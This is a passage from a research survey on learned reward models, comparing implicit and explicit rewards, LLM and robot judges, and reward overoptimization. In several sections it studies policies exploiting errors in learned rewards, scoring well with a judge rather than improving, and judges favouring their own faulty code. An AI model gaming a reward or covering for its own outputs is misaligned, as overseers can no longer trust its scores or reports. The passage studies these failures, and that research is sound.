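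In V-STaR, one model writes several chains of reasoning, and a separate DPO-trained model ranks them and picks the best. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that this gives less room to exploit errors in the reward than searching the DPO model directly, since a different model writes the candidates. In robotics, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used the log ratio of a small cloned policy as the reward for improving π0.5.

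In *AgentRM* (2025), a separately trained reward model worked better than either an implicit reward or a language model acting as judge at guiding language-model agents' search for better actions. It helped stronger policies more than weaker ones.

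## Whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy

In the AgentRM tests, a separately trained reward model worked better than an implicit one. Ng and Russell's claim that a reward describes a task more succinctly than a policy does may explain why. A simpler description should take fewer examples to learn, so a network might learn a good reward but only a mediocre policy from the same data.

### Checking a route and finding one

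In a maze of 20 by 20 squares, a program can check a proposed route by following it, making sure that no step goes through a wall, and seeing whether it ends at the goal. The program needs to know only the walls and the goal. A policy has to give a direction at each of the 399 squares other than the goal, and moving the goal from one end of a long corridor to the other reverses every direction in the corridor.

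Computer scientists say a problem has a generation-verification gap when checking an answer takes less work than producing one. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku in a minute, but filling one in takes much longer. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that for some problems a computer can check any solution quickly but has no method that always finds one quickly.

A policy differs from a reward more in the computation it requires than in the length of its description. "Take the shortest route to the goal" describes the best policy completely and is hardly longer than a description of the reward. But following it requires a search, and a network that must output the next move in a single pass can search only so far, so it must have learned many of the results in advance.

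In bounds like the log-loss theorem, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates it chooses among. A learner that already knows the maze's walls would choose among 400 possible goals or $4^{399}$ possible policies. The natural logarithms are about 6 and 553, so by this reckoning learning the policy takes about 90 times as many examples as learning the goal.

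*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that Ng and Russell implicitly assumed there are fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. This usually isn't true for language models. Developers tend to build a reward model by copying the policy's network and replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single score. The result is an explicit reward model, as opposed to the implicit one in the policy's probabilities. It has about as many parameters as the policy, and sometimes more, so there are as many candidate rewards as candidate policies.

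### A detour that should change nothing

Under idealized conditions, Swamy and colleagues proved that training through a reward model gives exactly the same policy as training on the comparisons directly. Let $y_i^+$ be the preferred answer in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the other one, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Leaving aside the reference policy, direct training looks for the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes

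$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\log\pi(y_i^+) - \log\pi(y_i^-)\big).$$

Two-stage training first looks for a reward $\hat r$ that maximizes the same expression with $r(y)$ in place of $\log\pi(y)$. Now assume that the two classes match, meaning that the possible rewards are exactly the functions that some available policy can express as log probabilities. Both searches then cover the same functions with the same objective, so they find the same one, and $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$. The second stage looks for the policy that maximizes the average reward plus a bonus for randomness:

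$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y) - \log\pi(y)].$$

This is the negative of the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$, so it is largest when the two are equal. The second stage therefore returns the policy that direct training had already found. A second theorem extends the result to DPO, which uses a reference policy, if the network can represent the best possible policies.

The theorems hold for any number of comparisons, as long as the optimization is exact. They are consistent with the data-processing inequality, a principle of information theory that processing data can't add information to it. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons and the pretrained network it started from. New answers written during the second stage don't add any either, since the same reward model scores them.

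### The summarization experiments

In practice, training through a reward model usually works better. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods on a standard task, summarizing forum posts, and kept everything else as similar as they could. They used Pythia language models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on summaries written by people. They then trained both the DPO policy and the explicit reward model from the same fine-tuned model, on the same human comparisons.

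*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used online DPO for the second stage. The current policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst as a new pair. The loss function and settings were the same as in ordinary DPO, so the methods differed only in their training pairs. GPT-4o then compared the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the win rates, in percent, from the paper's later conference version.

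| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human summaries only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| The same, with a second pass over the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

For the smaller model, online DPO scored 6.4 points higher when both methods started from the fine-tuned model and took the same number of training steps. The last row is more surprising, because a reward model trained on comparisons that the DPO policy had already seen still improved that policy by almost 10 points. A policy could achieve such a result merely by learning to score well with GPT-4o, so Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies on the training objective, without GPT-4o, and the online method still did better.

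### Explanations that did not fit

Some researchers had attributed the gap to the benefit of training on a policy's own outputs. Swamy and colleagues reply that the reward model labels those outputs, so the labels add no new human judgments. In principle, someone with the reward model could compute the best policy without sampling from the current one.

DPO might also be worse at keeping the policy close to the reference model, because it doesn't sample from the current policy during training. This probably contributes to the gap, but adding an explicit penalty to DPO closed only part of it in earlier work, and both methods in the experiments above used the same form of regularization.

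Redundant examples don't seem to explain the gap. They can make a solution easier to find even if they add no information, just as a Sudoku gets easier when somebody fills in squares the solver could have deduced. But if this explained the gap, adding more of them should have helped, and nearly tripling the number of posts used for online DPO raised the win rate only from 56.1 to 56.6 percent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 percent for the larger one.

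Another possible explanation was that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO still improved the DPO policy, from 56.8 to 65.2 percent, but when it started from the fine-tuned model, its lead over DPO shrank to 2 points. Swamy and colleagues had expected the smaller lead, because online DPO was now mostly relabeling the same kind of summaries with a less reliable judge. The result counts against the explanation, but less clearly than the failure of the extra posts.

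The remaining explanation was that explicit reward models generalize better, and the experiments confirmed this. On human comparisons held out from training, the explicit reward model based on the smaller network had a likelihood score of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for an implicit reward trained without a reference policy and 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. The ranking was the same when each picked the best of up to 25 new summaries, once there were enough candidates. But these results don't explain why two networks with the same starting point and the same data should generalize differently.

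### How simple rewards narrow the search

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that large networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. If good summaries are easier to recognize than to write, the first stage finds a fairly simple reward, and the second stage can only return a policy that is optimal for such a reward. In the maze, the learner picks one of 400 goals and then plans a route, so it considers only about 400 of the $4^{399}$ policies, while direct training has to choose among all of them.

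They proved that if the second stage loses nothing, two-stage training considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward and finds the one that best fits the comparisons. Direct training with the same restriction would do equally well, but they know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by learning a simple reward first.

This account also has to explain why an implicit reward, though still a reward, doesn't share the advantage. By the token-level formula for DPO, an implicit reward also includes the value of the text so far, which depends on everything the model might write next. It can therefore be computed from the policy with just a logarithm, without the planning needed to derive a policy from an ordinary reward, so a network that fits an implicit reward still has to learn what makes the policy harder to learn.

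A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of several summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Larger reward models did not noticeably help the smaller policy either, whereas a larger policy wrote better summaries. These results are consistent with judging summaries being easier than writing them, although noise in the human comparisons could also have kept the larger reward models from doing better.

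If this explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear when generating is no harder than verifying. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways, both with the smaller model.

In the first experiment, the summaries were only two words long, so a policy was little more than a list of scores turned into probabilities. Online DPO raised the DPO policy's win rate by only 1.3 points, from 21.9 to 23.2 percent, compared with almost 10 points for full summaries.

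They also kept the full length but changed the standard to ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words match, in order, those of a human-written summary hidden from the model. A perfect judge would have to encode all of these hidden summaries, and it could then produce perfect answers by copying them. DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

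The advantage should also vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would determine the right policy directly. Swamy and colleagues found no sign of this in the March 2025 version of their paper. The gap between DPO and online DPO stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points whether they used all the comparisons or a small fraction. They infer that the dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. This is plausible, but it means that this part of the theory is still untested.

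### A verifier that cannot generate

Four months later, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) rejected part of this account in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They agreed that implicit reward models are usually less accurate than explicit ones trained from the same network on the same comparisons, but denied that this is because implicit models have to learn to generate responses.

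The proof multiplies a reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength from DPO, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then $\delta$ higher than that of every wrong one, so the new model verifies answers perfectly. Yet its chance of producing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ and $\delta=3$, the implicit reward predicts a 95 percent preference for a correct answer over a wrong one. But if the reference model solved a problem once in a billion attempts, the new model solves it only about once in 50 million.

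To see whether training produces such models, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are tours of a network that follow its links, visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a tour is easy, but no known method always finds one quickly. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model from Pythia-1B on pairs consisting of a real cycle and an ordering of the points that was not one. On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the real cycle 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. When the implicit model had to write cycles itself, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

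### Surface tokens

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit reward models to their sensitivity to particular words. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Training it to prefer one answer also raises the scores of answers with similar representations. Since these representations capture much of the meaning, a paraphrase's score usually rises too. An implicit reward model can raise an answer's score only by making its tokens more probable. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, other tokens with the same meaning may become less probable.

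Suppose a model can answer a question with one of four words, and training teaches it to prefer "Yes" to "No". In the simplest case, where only the raw scores of those two words change, the result might look like this:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Sure | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.68 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.04 | −2.07 |
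| Nope | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.68 |

The model has learned the comparison but can't distinguish "Sure" from "Nope". Razin and colleagues proved more generally that when answers are one token long and training leaves the internal representations unchanged, an implicit reward model does no better than chance on pairs of tokens that appeared in no training answer. An explicit reward model can still rank these pairs correctly if the representations are suitably organized.

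Real training also changes the representations, and the effect can be even stronger. In one test, four language models learned to prefer a few answers that agreed with a statement to a few that disagreed. Both types of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones almost always preferred the answers that disagreed and were right only about 2 percent of the time.

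Larger tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them either on general chat (the UltraFeedback dataset) or on math (RewardMATH). They then changed either the subject or the wording, for instance by paraphrasing the chat answers or translating them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
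|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Chat in other words or languages | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Math and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Math | New math examples | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Math | Math in a different form | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Math | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Explicit reward models did clearly better when the wording changed. After training on chat, however, implicit ones were 10 points better at judging math and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. We can learn little from the near-tie in the last row, because both types performed close to chance.

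The old argument depends on a reward that still works in new circumstances, and a new subject is arguably a bigger change than a translation. On the new subject, the score taken from a policy did at least as well as the separately learned reward.

### What is left of succinctness at equal size

Swamy and colleagues argue that implicit reward models judge less well because a generator is hard to learn. Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian cycle example is a direct counterexample to this as a general rule. But Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why two-stage training produces better policies, which was Swamy and colleagues' main question. They add that reliance on surface tokens could be another reason DPO does worse.

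The token-level formula suggests how both could be right. A model that almost never completes a Hamiltonian cycle gives nearly the same value to every partial tour until the last few points, so its implicit reward requires little more than a check at the end. A fine-tuned model often writes decent summaries, and a good or bad opening changes how good the finished summary is likely to be, so the implicit reward has to include a forecast at every word. On this reading, how much forecasting the implicit reward adds depends on how good the starting model is, though neither group tested this.

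The two tests without a gap don't conclusively favor either account. Both accounts predict the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L rewards particular words and a preference for them is therefore no handicap. The two-word summaries fit Swamy and colleagues' account better, since sensitivity to wording should affect short answers too.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal reason why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy with a network of the same size. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the text. The values a policy must learn combine this reward with the reference model's behavior, so they may depend on all $d$ features. For a simple task with two-token answers, the paper proves that with $n$ comparisons the error of an explicit reward model can fall to about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at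 least of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, $k\log d$ is about 345, so the reward model needs roughly a third as many comparisons, ignoring constants.

This advantage depends on a method that looks specifically for rewards with few relevant features, and Razin and colleagues object that the method is tailored to the example. For a computationally efficient version, Shi and colleagues proved only that the error is at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where their lower bound for DPO applies. Their experiments offer stronger support, because with ordinary training of a 774-million-parameter model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the explicit reward model judged better than DPO's implicit one as the data became scarce.

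They also show that direct training does better than two-stage training, even with unlimited data, when the reward network can't represent what people want but the policy network can represent the best policy. This is because the first stage, which learns the reward, discards information that the second can't restore. In their experiments, two-stage training did better when they froze half of the policy network and had a perfect reward model, but did worse when they trained only the last part of the reward network.

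Reward and policy networks of equal size take the same space to write down. The succinctness claim holds only in a weaker sense, that a network can often learn to judge from fewer human comparisons than it needs to learn to act well. Even this depends on pretraining, because every reward model in these studies started from a language model that already represented much of what its text meant. Ng and Russell also had in mind rewards inferred from demonstrations, which none of these experiments tested.

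## Reward models built from pretrained models

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward can start from the same kind of broad model as a pretrained policy. It is therefore unfair to compare a pretrained policy that copes with a new kitchen to a reward fitted only to a few dozen demonstrations. Ordinary reward models output only a score, while a generative reward model keeps the language model's last layer and gives its judgment as text.

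### Verdicts and critiques as scores

The simplest generative reward model answers a multiple-choice question. Its prompt contains a user's request, two answers and an instruction to reply "A" if the first answer is better and "B" if the second is. The score comes from the probability of the letter. Language models tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. If $y$ is the answer to be scored and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is another answer to the same request $x$, the reward is

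$$r(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{A}\mid x, y, y_{\text{ref}}) + P(\text{B}\mid x, y_{\text{ref}}, y)\right].$$

An answer that the model prefers with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second gets a score of 0.75.

GRAM's training has two stages. The network first learns to write two different answers to the same request, with no information about which is better. It then learns from labeled comparisons, with a target of 90 percent for the preferred letter and 10 percent for the other. Let $z$ be the difference between the two letters' logits and let $\epsilon$ be 0.1. The loss for one comparison is then

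$$-\log\sigma(z) + \epsilon z.$$

The first term is the loss of an ordinary reward model, with $z$ in place of the difference between two scores, so a generative reward model fits the same formula for human preferences as an ordinary one. Minimizing this term alone would push $z$ up without limit. With the second term, the loss is smallest when $z$ is about 2.2, where the preferred letter has a probability of 0.9.

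However, the two kinds generalize differently. Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same labeled comparisons. The table shows their percentage accuracy on new examples from the training dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

| Reward model | Same dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a single score | 69.3 | 74.1 |
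| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 |

GRAM's gains on RewardBench were 11.0 and 5.1 points. The plain generative model did worse than the ordinary one on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data, which is what the old argument for inferring rewards is about. GRAM also needed few labels for a new task. With 3,000 comparisons of summaries, it reached 75.6 percent accuracy, close to the 77.8 percent of a model trained on all 92,000. It needed so few partly because its first stage used unlabeled summaries. In a test with 5,000 comparisons, removing those summaries lowered accuracy from 71.6 to 67.4 percent.

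Other judges write at length before they give a score. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, writes principles that suit the request, then a critique of the answers, then a score from 1 to 10 for each. It may write different principles each time it runs, so the system runs it repeatedly and adds up the scores. Repeating an ordinary reward model would add nothing, because it returns the same number every time. Summing 32 samples raised DeepSeek-GRM's average on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 71.0 percent, or to 72.8 percent when a second model discarded the less reliable half. A single critique written without principles averaged 67.5 percent.

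Critiques did not help on questions with checkable answers, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 percent even with 32 samples and the filter, while an ordinary reward model built from the same base model scored 66.7 percent.

### Principles and rubrics as inputs

An ordinary reward model has one standard of quality fixed in its parameters, and changing the standard takes new comparisons and more training. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the standard part of the input, as a written principle. A company might want short answers from a customer-service chatbot and detailed ones from a research assistant, so the model should reverse its ranking of the same two answers when the principle changes.

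To test this, the researchers wrote 200 principles and used 50 of them in a benchmark. Ten language models answered prompts under these principles, and four others ranked the answers. The benchmark kept the 1,002 rankings that two people both accepted. Existing reward models generalized poorly to it, while RewardAnything adapted to new principles without retraining. Because the people only accepted or rejected rankings that language models had proposed, the benchmark may miss cases where people would have ranked the answers differently.

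A rubric divides the standard into separate criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s$ is a judge's score for criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A rubric for medical advice might give 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 2 for plain language and −4 for an unsafe dose. These weights supply the trade-offs that "put the cups away" left open. But a judge still has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges sometimes give high scores when the required information is missing altogether.

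### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrain a reward model without using any standard of quality. For each prompt, they take two answers from one language model and a third from another. They give the reward model the first answer as a reference and train it to score the second, which came from the same model, above the third. This requires no human judgment, so computation is the main limit on the supply of examples.

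The reward model then learns from human preferences. People rank three answers to a prompt, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst, using the best as the reference. When the reward model is used to train a policy, each prompt comes with a good reference answer, and the policy gets a higher reward the closer the model judges its answer to be to that reference. Generative adversarial imitation, which failed in the maze with the moved wall, used a similar network but needed a new one for each task.

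The researchers used one reward model with 7 billion parameters to train four language models. They also trained three of the four to imitate the reference answers directly. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before | Imitating the references | Trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, 8 billion parameters | 56.5 | 56.4 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.4 | – | 56.3 |
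| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 64.5 | 65.8 | 70.5 |

With the same prompts and reference answers, imitation hardly helped, while training with the reward added 6 to 9 points. The comparison somewhat favors the reward, because the reward model was also trained on human rankings that were not used for imitation. For InternLM3, an ordinary reward model trained on those rankings gave a score of 59.7. Adding the reference answers raised this to 60.8, and adding the pretraining raised it to 63.2.

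### Scoring video of unfamiliar tasks

Researchers used to build robot rewards for one task at a time. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that takes a written instruction and a video of a robot, and estimates at each frame how far the task has advanced and whether it is done. The model started as a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms.

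In a successful demonstration, the training target for progress is the share of the time that has passed. Failed attempts have no such target, so Robometer also learned from pairs of videos. It was trained to prefer a success to a failure, a run that matches the instruction to a run of another task, and a normal video to one partly rewound so that the robot seemed to undo its work.

The main test used 976 new recordings, with three kinds of body absent from training. The researchers measured how well each model's final scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, and the best rival, *RoboReward* (2026), scored 0.50. Removing failed recordings from training lowered Robometer's score to 0.54, and removing the pairs as well lowered it to 0.31. A smaller network trained on the same data,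 but without starting from the vision-language model, scored 0.01. Broad pretraining seems to matter at least as much for this reward model as for the robot policies it is meant to improve.

Robometer's scores then served as the reward for a robot running π0, an earlier policy from Physical Intelligence. The robot's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 percent in at most 45 minutes of practice. With RoboReward's scores, it reached only 55 percent, partly because that model often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

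Pretrained models can also help a reward inferred from demonstrations work in new settings. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) found that such rewards often fail to transfer because they depend on coincidences in the training data. In their method, a language model infers the person's intent by contrasting preferred behavior with other behavior. The system then matches each new situation to a training situation that is equivalent for that intent, and uses that situation's reward. In simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching by appearance or by general similarity of meaning. The approach is close to what Ng and Russell had in mind, except that much of the transfer depends on what the language model learned in pretraining.

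A larger independent test had mixed results. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested 27 evaluators, including Robometer, on 1,117 videos of real robots. When attempts at a task differed in how much the robot had completed, the three best evaluators gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice.

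But none of these reward models reliably detected when a robot lost progress. Robometer detected about 26 percent of such moments, though it caught more than half of the cases in which a robot achieved something and then undid it. The hardest errors to detect were those in which the robot placed an object neatly in the wrong spot, which looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. Current robot reward models are therefore better suited to choosing among finished attempts than to guiding each movement.

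### One network, two uses

Some reward models are now policies in the technical sense. Yu and colleagues call their reward model a policy because it generates text one word at a time and was trained by reinforcement learning to write evaluations. DeepSeek-GRM was trained similarly, with a reward of 1 when it gave the best answer the top score and −1 otherwise. A policy's probabilities can also serve as an implicit reward. So architecture, pretraining and training method no longer distinguish reward models from policies.

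The remaining difference is that a policy has to produce an outcome, while a reward compares outcomes that something else has produced. Robometer can score a video of human hands even though it cannot move a hand. A motor command that lifts a cup with one arm may drop it with another, but a cup on a shelf looks much the same whichever arm put it there. Russell's argument therefore also applies when the robot's body changes.

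A reward can also train policies its developers did not anticipate, as it did with the four language models in the table above. A policy can train another policy by supplying examples to imitate, but the student then learns from the teacher's own answers. By contrast, a good judge can give its highest score to an answer it could not have written. The reward in that table is a partial exception because it measures closeness to a reference, so an answer better than the reference might score lower because it differs.

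Not every network called a reward has these advantages. For a reward to carry over between policies, its score has to depend on the outcome and the task, and as little as possible on which policy did the work. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* describes failure detectors that read a policy's internal activity and must be refitted for each new policy. Some other scores predict how well a particular policy will finish from the current state, so the same half-folded shirt scores higher when a more skilled policy is folding it. The survey also doesn't count a policy's action probabilities as an evaluation, because they describe which actions are likely, not whether the robot has completed the task.

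### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

The objection to this view is that a judge and a policy built from the same model may make the same mistakes. A model that writes faulty code because it misunderstands a problem may misunderstand the problem again when it checks the code.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with programming problems. They turned each unit test, a small program that checks the code, into a criterion, and asked twelve language models whether their own and each other's code would pass. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, right 97 percent of the time. But when code had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly say it passed if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. Most of the other judges showed a much smaller bias, and a few showed none.

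*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cautions that a judge may favor its own answers because they are better. That can't explain GPT-5's result, which counts only code that had failed. GPT-5's failures may be subtler than those of weaker models, though Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains when they control for difficulty. Whatever the explanation, a GPT-5 judge used to train GPT-5 would miss the errors.

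Using a different model as the judge helps less than it would if models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. At that rate, a judge that marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, and is wrong on half of the questions the policy gets wrong, would approve 30 percent of the policy's wrong answers. It would approve 17 percent if the two chose wrong options independently. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

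Panels of judges have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, ten such judges are worth about

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

independent ones. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference without removing it. Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models built to choose among fixed answers, and language models repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors.

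*Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT and Claude judges, which favored their own model families, but not in Llama and Mistral judges. The objection also applies less to Robometer and the policy discriminator, because both had evidence that the policies they trained lacked. Robometer learned from recordings of real failures, and the policy discriminator learned from human rankings and receives a reference answer for each prompt. A language model that judges its own answers from a bare instruction has no such evidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share before relying on their votes.

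## What the failures of learned reward models show

A judge that wrongly approves one answer in a hundred does little harm if people only use it to grade finished work. But training a policy on its scores makes the wrongly approved answers more common, so the accuracy premise requires more than a good benchmark average.

### How performance rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the intended reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a policy against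 each one and tracked how the intended reward changed.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, which for best-of-n is $\sqrt{\log n - (n-1)/n}$. Measured from the starting policy's average, the intended reward followed

$$R(d) = d(a - bd).$$

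The number $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how soon the gain disappears. With the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, the intended reward is 0.9 at $d=1$, peaks at 2.5 at $d=5$ and returns to 0 at $d=10$, while the score from the learned reward keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Since 60,000 answers only bring $d$ to about 3.2, the declines they saw with this method began at a smaller $d$ than in the illustration. For reinforcement learning, the formula was $d(a - b\log d)$, with different values of $a$ and $b$.

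Random noise in the scores would not explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the intended reward plus independent noise, and the two follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average, because noise accounts for the other 2. Picking higher-scoring answers would still always help, though by less than the gain in score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the score may keep rising with length after length has stopped helping. More data and larger reward models both reduced the problem. Larger policies gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize more.

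These curves also allow a direct check of the old argument's conclusion. The starting policy had learned to imitate answers written by people, so $R(d)>0$ means that optimizing the learned reward beats copying. In the illustration, performance starts to fall at $d=5$, which is a reason to stop there, but the optimized policy remains better than the starting policy until $d=10$. However, these experiments involved no change of environment, and they leave out any errors that human judges would make.

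### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

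The first term comes from the number of answers compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so a policy can learn about at most that many. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of $N$ random answers is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent.

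To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak performance, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. Because $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

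They advise letting the divergence grow in proportion to $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This suggests why a learned reward has trouble with a large change in the environment. Suppose a wall goes up and the only good route is one that the old policy takes once in a million runs. A policy that always takes this route has a divergence of $\log 10^6$, or about 13.8, from the old one. By the rule, a divergence this large requires on the order of a million comparisons. Real reward models may need far fewer, because the theory assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another. The divergence would also be much smaller for a pretrained policy that already takes the route once in a hundred runs.

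### Training fresh policies on finished rewards

Many systems learn a reward model and a policy together. In each round, the policy trains against the current reward model, people compare samples of its latest behavior, and their comparisons are used to update the reward model. The final policy may do well only because each update corrected the reward model's errors before the policy learned bad behavior from them. In that case, the final reward model would be of little use to anyone training a new policy.

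McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing learned reward models and training new policies on them from scratch in the same environment. In one test, on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained, up to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each.

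More practice improved the original policies but made the fresh ones worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that after long practice most of the compared clips showed good running, so the reward model had too few examples of bad running to guide a fresh policy, which starts by moving at random.

A second test shows the cause more clearly. An agent in a 20-by-20 grid earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policies stayed there, so the data hardly covered the other room, and the reward network sometimes gave squares in that room very high scores for no reason. McKinney and colleagues call these scores "reward delusions". Some of the fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the scores from five reward networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. The networks scored the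 unfamiliar room differently from one another, so averaging lowered the falsely high scores.

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward can't train a new policy, the method has really learned a policy, and the reward was only a training aid. If so, some apparent successes of reward learning are not evidence for Ng and Russell's claim, which is about rewards that are useful by themselves.

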